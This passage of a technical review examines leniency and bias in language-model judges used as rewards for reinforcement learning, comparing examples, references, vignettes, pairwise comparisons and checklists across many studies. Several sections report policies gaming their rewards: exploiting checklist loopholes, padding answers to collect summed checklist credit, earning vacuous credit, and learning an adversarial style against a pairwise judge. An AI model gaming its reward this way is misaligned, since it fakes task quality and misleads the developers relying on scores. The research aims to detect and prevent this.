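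On a second task, checking whether a response followed a set of instructions, the examples made no significant difference to either judge when it checked each instruction separately. The example essays had answered the same assignment as the essays being graded, while the example responses came with different instructions and criteria. Presumably an example is more useful when the judge can compare it directly with the work being graded. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so again it can't show whether the judges became more or less lenient.

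The mix of examples can greatly change how lenient a judge is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* kept 200 answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the four example verdicts in the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the study's error counts.

| Accepted and rejected examples | Judge's acceptance rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
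|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 73% | 38% | 0.36 |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 63% | 46% | 0.17 |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55% | 68% | 38% | 0.30 |
| 3 and 1 | 86% | 94% | 76% | 0.18 |

The judge became lenient when most of its examples were accepted ones, and 66 of its 73 errors were false acceptances. Checking accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed this, because the judge made more errors, 82, with the first balanced set.

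The difference in the last column determines how fast a policy learns from pass-or-fail rewards. It was about half as large with mostly accepted examples as with mostly rejected ones. But it was just as low with the first balanced set, so the choice of examples matters as well as their balance.

It isn't clear why the skew toward rejection had so little effect. The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting, so the accepted examples reinforced that lean while the rejected ones had to overcome it. But in three of the four tests with balanced examples, across these videos and a second set of videos, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did, which doesn't look like a lean toward accepting. The asymmetry could also come from the particular examples used, since only one set was skewed in each direction and the set with mostly accepted examples had a different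 mix of question types from the others.

Still, developers often choose good answers as examples, and that skew caused the problem here. Including as many rejected examples as accepted ones takes no extra effort.

### Learning from human ratings

A developer with a set of human ratings can show some of them to the judge, train the judge on them, or use them to rescale its scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The judges rated the clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness of 405 answers. In the table, a spread of 1 means the judge's scores vary as much as the human scores.

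| Version of the judge | Models tested | Spread | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Examples in the prompt | 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Trained on human ratings | 3 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Trained on prompts that include examples | 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Trained, then shown human-rated examples when scoring | 1 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Training on human ratings more than tripled the spread of the scores, bringing it close to the human spread. The correlation reached only 0.13, though it should have risen a lot if crowding had been the main problem. The judges learned to use more of the scale, but their assessments stayed much the same. In the formula *s* = *f*(*q* + *b*), the training changed *f* but did little to bring *q* + *b* closer to the human view.

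Mukherjee and colleagues got the highest correlation with human scores, 0.184, by showing a trained judge human-rated examples while it scored. Rescaling a trained judge's scores to fit human ratings never matched this, and was unreliable with fewer than about 40 rated answers. However, they tested the use of examples during scoring on only one model, and a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in human scores.

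The comparison is also unfair to rescaling, which is meant to correct severity and spread, because correlation ignores both. Replacing each score *s* with *a* + *cs*, where *c* is positive, can't change the scores' correlation with human scores on a single criterion. It can affect only the pooled result, by changing how much the scores on each of the four criteria vary. So the study is evidence that rated examples can improve a judge's assessments a little, but not that they correct leniency better than rescaling does.

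### Reference answers as a check on leniency

A judge may pass poor work because it has nothing better to compare it with. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyEval*, saw leniency and saturation when judges graded machine-written literature reviews with only a rubric, so they gave the judge a human-written review of the same topic. They report that this made the judge less generous toward vague or shallow work, but they don't publish scores from the same judge without the human review.

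The results suggest some saturation remained. The best system averaged 5.00 out of 5 for relevance on 20 computer science topics, so every review must have received the top score or close to it. Its average for originality was 3.05. The human-written review may have helped more with originality, or the machine-written reviews may simply have been relevant but unoriginal.

Other studies did compare judges with and without a reference. Yamauchi and colleagues found that removing a reference answer that deserved a 5 lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.64 for GPT-4o and from 0.64 to 0.58 for Llama. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that references made judges more accurate at choosing between two answers and at scoring one. Neither result separates leniency from other errors. Zhou's math experiment remains the clearest evidence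 about leniency. In it, false acceptance fell to about 1% when the judge first wrote down its own answer. A reference can't settle the score of open-ended work in the same way, because a good reply may look nothing like it. A judge that relies on the reference too heavily could become severe toward unusual but good responses.

### Vignettes for judges

There may be no published test of anchoring vignettes on language model judges, but the method would be easy to apply. The developer would choose two fixed replies, one weak and one strong, and have every judge score them. If a judge gives the weak reply *z*<sub>1</sub>, the strong reply *z*<sub>2</sub> and a new reply *y*, the corrected score in the simplest version of King's method is

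$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < z_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } y = z_1 \\ 3 & \text{if } z_1 < y < z_2 \\ 4 & \text{if } y = z_2 \\ 5 & \text{if } y > z_2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose one judge gives the two fixed replies a 5 and an 8, and a stricter judge gives them a 3 and a 6. If the first judge gives a new reply a 7 and the second gives it a 5, both corrected scores are 3. If both judges give it a 7, the corrected scores are 3 and 5, because only the second judge scored it above the strong reply.

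The judge should score each fixed reply in a separate call. If the prompt for the new reply included the fixed replies and their scores, they would act as examples and could pull the new reply's score toward theirs.

This correction would be useful for pass marks and for comparing judges or versions of a judge. It would do little for GRPO, which already removes uniform leniency within a response group. It also can't separate replies that the judge has scored equally, and it may create new ties, since every score between those of the two fixed replies becomes a 3. The correction relies on the judge treating the fixed replies and the policy's replies alike, which is likely to stop being true as training goes on. If the policy learns to write replies that the judge overrates, the scores for the fixed replies will stay the same, so the correction won't detect the problem.

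### Do better instructions produce a better policy?

None of the above studies of labels, examples or human ratings trained a policy with the improved judge. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without reference answers, but they used the references to repair the rubric rather than to score responses.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on checklists. At each step, a judge looked at the highest-scoring response to a prompt and decided whether it had exploited a loophole in the checklist. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the model wrote a Python script, which met the criterion that the output be a script. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, and any later response that violated it would get a reward of zero. The judge could compare the response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1 in one version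 of the experiment, but had no reference in another.

The table shows results on three benchmarks that measure how well a model follows instructions and answers difficult requests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Training | InfoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 1.20 | 0.5 |
| Fixed checklist | 81.2 | 2.65 | 2.0 |
| Checklist repaired without references | 77.4 | 2.57 | 4.4 |
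| Checklist repaired with references | 82.9 | 2.91 | 5.3 |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 82.2 | 2.73 | 1.3 |

The policy did worse on two of the three benchmarks with repairs made without references than with no repairs. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions made with a reference and 67.1% of those made without one. A mistaken repair is harmful because it can reduce the reward for a good response to zero.

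Some of the benefit may come from GPT-4.1's knowledge rather than from better judging. A policy trained only to imitate the reference answers did nearly as well on InfoBench, but much worse on Arena-Hard. The references were also not used in scoring, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that sees a reference while scoring is less lenient, or whether a policy trained on those scores improves.

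## Do comparisons or yes-or-no checklists work better than a single score?

A judge that never gives less than a 7 can still pick the better of two answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on such choices in 1927. He observed that raters tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone, as *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) recounts.

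### Why leniency drops out of a comparison

In the many-facet Rasch model, a judge's severity *α* lowers the log-odds of a higher score. When the judge compares responses A and B, the same severity applies to both and cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{P(\text{B preferred})} = (q_A - \alpha) - (q_B - \alpha) = q_A - q_B$$

If A is better than B by 1, the judge prefers A 73% of the time, and if A is better by 2, 88% of the time. The judge's leniency doesn't change these percentages. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this version in 1952. Thurstone's version uses a normal curve and gives similar results.

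Comparisons also remove the effect of central tendency, as long as the bias doesn't change the order of the responses. A judge whose underlying ratings of two responses are 4.9 and 5.1 would score both as 5 but can still pick the second. If ties are allowed, though, the judge can overuse them as it would the middle of a scale.

Comparisons don't remove a judge's content preferences. In the formula *s* = *f*(*q* + *b*), a comparison removes *f* but leaves *b*, so a judge biased toward polish will still pick the polished answer.

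Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that when the reward is the share of comparisons a response wins, the advantages depend only on the order of the underlying values. GRPO already removes uniform leniency, but comparisons also protect against ceilings and rounding. The judge that added 4 points but couldn't go above 10 gave the same score to the two best of the four responses, which had qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If it compares the responses correctly, they win 0, 1, 2 and 3 comparisons, and their advantages after division are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as with an accurate judge. But responses with qualities of 2, 7.8, 7.9 and 8 would also get those advantages, because comparisons ignore the distances between qualities.

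### Lawyers and language models judging legal work

For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to do 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the outputs. For some tasks, they scored each output on a detailed rubric that other legal experts had written, and for the rest they compared outputs in pairs.

The comparisons matched the intended order better than rubric scores did. Lawyers picked the better output in 66.9% of single comparisons, while rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scores.

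All eight language models the team tested also did better with comparisons than with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the better output 89% of the time when comparing and 47% with the rubric. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 60% and 43%.

Length is a serious problem for this result. The output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so a judge that always chose the longer output would have scored almost perfectly. The researchers then regenerated the weaker outputs to make them longer than the excellent ones and had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The share that favored the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Longer legal work may be more thorough, and the new outputs could have improved in other ways, but much of the comparisons' advantage could come from a preference for length. The researchers did not repeat this test with the language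 models.

Another weakness of the rubrics was that deductions for faults erased the difference between the levels. GPT-5.4 gave the three levels an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for things done well and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 for faults, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, its average rubric scores put two levels in the intended order in 71% of cases, the same as its comparisons. The deductions may have been right, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes, in which case the supposedly excellent outputs weren't always better.

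### One judge scoring, ranking and comparing

Yu tested the formats on a task with a known result. The judges read short descriptions of what happened during simulated moon landings and either scored each one from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from the same point in the landing, or compared two at a time. Yu then checked how often each format put a pair in the same order as the simulator's own reward, counting ties as half right.

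| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge, Flash, was better at ranking but worse at scoring. It gave a 9 to 731 of the 2,046 descriptions and a 0 to 274, while only 2.7% of the pairs in its rankings were tied.

Ties explain much of the gap. If half of Flash's pairs are tied and count as half right, its scores must have been right in about 61% of the other pairs. The same calculation gives 63% for Flash-Lite. Without ties, ranking still has an advantage, but a smaller one. Putting several items in one prompt doesn't prevent ties, because the judge can still give them all a 4 unless it has to put them in order.

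The low accuracy is partly due to a simulator rule that was missing from the judges' instructions. Some landers were standing still but got no landing bonus because their engines were firing slightly. The rankings were always right when one lander had crashed and the other hadn't.

Yu also trained a policy to land on the left half of the pad, a requirement that the simulator's reward ignored. In the first attempt, every landing crashed. Before training, Flash-Lite had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of test pairs, but early in training it had to compare one crash with another, and the descriptions didn't give the lander's speed. With better descriptions, 99% of the runs that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for a policy trained on the simulator's reward. But only 27% of runs landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. The judge's choices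 between crashes of similar severity were still close to random. This experiment did use a language model's comparisons for training, but the policy it trained was a small control program, not a language model.

### What comparisons cost

Scoring eight responses individually takes eight calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 32 responses, individual scoring takes 32 calls and comparing every pair takes 496, or 992 with both orders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge, which scores each response individually.

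Some designs need fewer calls. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes comparing one response with each of the others, which takes 14 calls for a group of eight when each pair is judged in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that the rewards then depend on which response the developer picks for the comparisons. Yu's judges ranked a whole group in one call almost as accurately as they compared pairs, but they were ranking short descriptions. Ranking 32 long answers in one prompt may be much harder.

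A preference for whichever answer comes first can reverse a verdict, but if the order is random, the preference adds noise without favoring any kind of response. In Yu's simulation on the standard landing task, a policy trained on correct comparisons scored 262, and one trained with order effects corrupting about a quarter of the comparisons scored 250. The score was 258 when errors were confined to close comparisons and 70 when they were random across all pairs. Order effects were small in the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested.

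A judge's comparisons may also contradict its scores or one another. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured both problems with Llama-3.1-70B in *TrustJudge*. On a 5-point scale, the model's scores and comparisons disagreed for 23.3% of pairs. Not all of these disagreements are reversals, because they include pairs to which the model gave equal scores but picked a winner when comparing them.

The comparisons contradicted each other in 15.2% of the sets of responses the researchers tested. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. More often, it called A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C. This last pattern can be reasonable, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict, so some of these ties were order effects. When they instead added the judge's probabilities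 from both orders, the inconsistency fell to 4.4%. Using a finer scale and averaging over the judge's probabilities reduced the conflict between scores and comparisons to 14.9%.

Circular preferences may do little harm in training. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response wins half of its comparisons, so its advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from that group, but the circular preferences don't push it in a wrong direction.

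Ignoring how far apart two rewards are can do more damage. In one of Yu's examples, an action earns 1 point 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise, for an average of −1.1. It still beats an action that always earns 0 in nine comparisons out of ten, so training on comparisons favors it. In Yu's tests, GRPO with ordinary numerical rewards also favored the worse action, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a language model, the equivalent would be a style of answer that is usually slightly better but occasionally dangerous.

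Comparisons also can't show that every response is bad. The best of eight bad answers still wins all its comparisons. Ordinary GRPO has this problem with scores too, but a developer who uses scores can add a floor like the one Garg and colleagues used. With comparisons, the developer would have to add a response of known, barely acceptable quality to each group and see which responses beat it.

### Checklists as rewards

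A checklist, unlike a comparison, still gives each response its own reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Full correction would take 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the safe advice is to give about 150 in the first four hours. The table applies the weights from the paper's training runs to two invented answers. Answer A calculates carefully and recommends all 780, while answer B recommends 150 and briefly explains why.

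| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why only part of the dose is given at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | Yes | No |
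| Doesn't ignore the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A earns 2.7 points, for a reward of 0.51, and answer B earns 2.6, for a reward of 0.49. Answer A, the dangerous one, gets the higher reward even though every verdict is correct.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they compared several rewards on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The policy scored 23.9% after training on plain ratings from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge could compare the response with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge read a rubric written for the question.

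That last policy also trained on a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole checklist. This did better overall than adding up yes-or-no verdicts, so the study is good evidence for giving a judge specific criteria, but not for replacing its score with separate marks. The source of the criteria also mattered, since rubrics written without a reference answer gave only 32.0%.

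Later training studies mostly support the same distinction. In *ARES* (2026), policies averaged 52.7 on seven benchmarks after training with question-specific rubrics, 51.8 with a general rubric, and 49.5 with a judge that gave an overall score without a rubric. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared a checklist with a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole response. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the checklist did 3.4 points better on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better on IFEval, but the checklist kept a small lead in mathematics. A stronger judge can presumably keep track of the requirements without a list.

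Checklists also show a developer where a response failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a developer can use two responses' checklist marks to work out which is better, but can't recover the marks from a preference between them. If a response has the right final answer but no supporting reasoning, the marks record both facts.

### The trouble with adding up the marks

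The bicarbonate example fits a wider pattern. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, changing only how the criteria were turned into a reward. It then measured coverage (the score on detailed checklists like those used in training) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria written by physicians). DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
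|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all required for credit | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Adding up the yes-or-no verdicts raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria. One was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text. Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness, because a policy whose answers were 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 on that measure.

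Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to test how each change affected the reward. Mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore make up for leaving out a key recommendation by mentioning relevant items without analyzing them.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group limits this exchange, but it makes rewards sparser. When the researchers put every criterion in one group, about two-thirds of the response groups had identical rewards. All the policies trained with reinforcement learning on these checklists still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, so changing how the criteria are added up solves only part of the problem. The effect also depends on the task. Appropriateness fell in medicine, science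 and dialogue, but rose by 16 points in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

Another possible remedy is to weight the checklist items better. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the family of models that includes the Rasch model to learn how informative each verdict is about a response's quality. But learned weights can't reward anything the checklist omits. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyze every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A checklist from a single generic evaluator rewarded listing all the companies. When the model wrote criteria from several perspectives, such as a user's and an expert's, the checklist instead rewarded admitting that the task was impractical. Training on these broader checklists raised scores by 1.7 and 3.4 points on two benchmarks.

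A model can also use comparisons to write the checklist. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model compare pairs of responses during training and turn the differences into new criteria. Policies trained this way did better than those trained on fixed human-written checklists or on a judge's overall ratings. The format of the reward stayed the same, but the new criteria could cover tricks the policy had just learned.

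### Leniency inside a yes-or-no verdict

A judge can still be lenient about each criterion on a checklist. In one case from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asked how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varied by region. The checklist required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

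Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*. To test how common it is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the general statements. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted general statements and left the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
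|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content lowered the chance of credit by only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures correspond roughly to *t* − *f*, which determines how fast a model learns from pass-or-fail rewards. They probably overstate how lenient the judges are across all responses, because the test included only criteria that the judge had already credited once. Some of the edits may also have left traces of the deleted content.

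Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If the judge gives the checkup response 1 for satisfaction but 0 for content, the response earns nothing for that criterion. Policies trained with the full method were 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, than those trained with an unchanged judge. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the gain was about 3 points. The method also revised the rubrics, adjusted their weights and added a separate reward for including key facts, so the three scores may account for only part of these gains.

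### Two grades or three?

Pass-or-fail marks also hide how well a response meets a criterion. If a criterion requires three tax exceptions, an answer that names two gets the same failing mark as one that names none. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as the result of a judge comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. If passing answers move from 0.8 to 1.0 and failing answers from 0.6 to 0.4, no verdict changes, so a developer who sees only the verdicts can't detect the shift. A middle grade for scores from 0.5 to 0.7 would reveal the drop among failing answers.

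Cole recommends at least three grades, such as 0, 0.5 and 1 for not met, partly met and fully met. To test this, Cole took a judge's marks on math and science answers and stretched the hidden scores for one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass-or-fail results, but with three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

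These changes were constructed, and the calculation assumes normally distributed scores. The underlying model didn't fit HealthBench. A flattering style might raise all the criteria together, as real improvement would, and even a continuous scale can't reveal such a change. More importantly, the study tested whether a developer could detect a change, not whether training with three grades produces a better policy.

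Training results are mixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrote its groups of criteria, adding conditions that would void the credit, and got an appropriateness of 36.3 with four levels of credit and 36.8 with pass-or-fail marks. But Zhang and colleagues got better policies from rating each criterion than from true-or-false verdicts when the judge was strong enough. A middle grade is probably most useful on short checklists, because a long one gives partial credit through its many marks.

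### Which format suits which bias

| Problem with the judge | Format that helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equally lenient toward every response | GRPO needs no change; comparisons help when different judges' verdicts are combined | Follows from the formulas |
| Gives many responses the same score | Ranking or comparing | Evaluation, and one small training test on simulated landings |
| Overlooks requirements | An overall score from a judge that reads a checklist | Training |
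| Gives credit for missing content | Separate checks for content and support | Training, but combined with other changes |
| Lets its overall impression affect every criterion | A separate call for each criterion | Evaluation |
| Prefers long or polished answers | None of these formats by itself | Evaluation and training |

When the lawyers compared outputs, their preferences largely followed length. The policy trained on the sum of checklist marks wrote answers four times as long as before. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the policy trained with a pairwise judge learned an adversarial style of answer that scored well on Arena-Hard.

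Most of the evidence that comparing is more accurate than scoring comes from evaluation, and it doesn't guarantee that training on comparisons will produce a better policy. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews studies of reward functions learned from scores or preferences and finds that pairwise training helped in mathematics and speech assessment but had no consistent advantage in Atari games. A developer could also combine the formats by having a judge read a checklist and then rank the whole group. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons this way but didn't test it.
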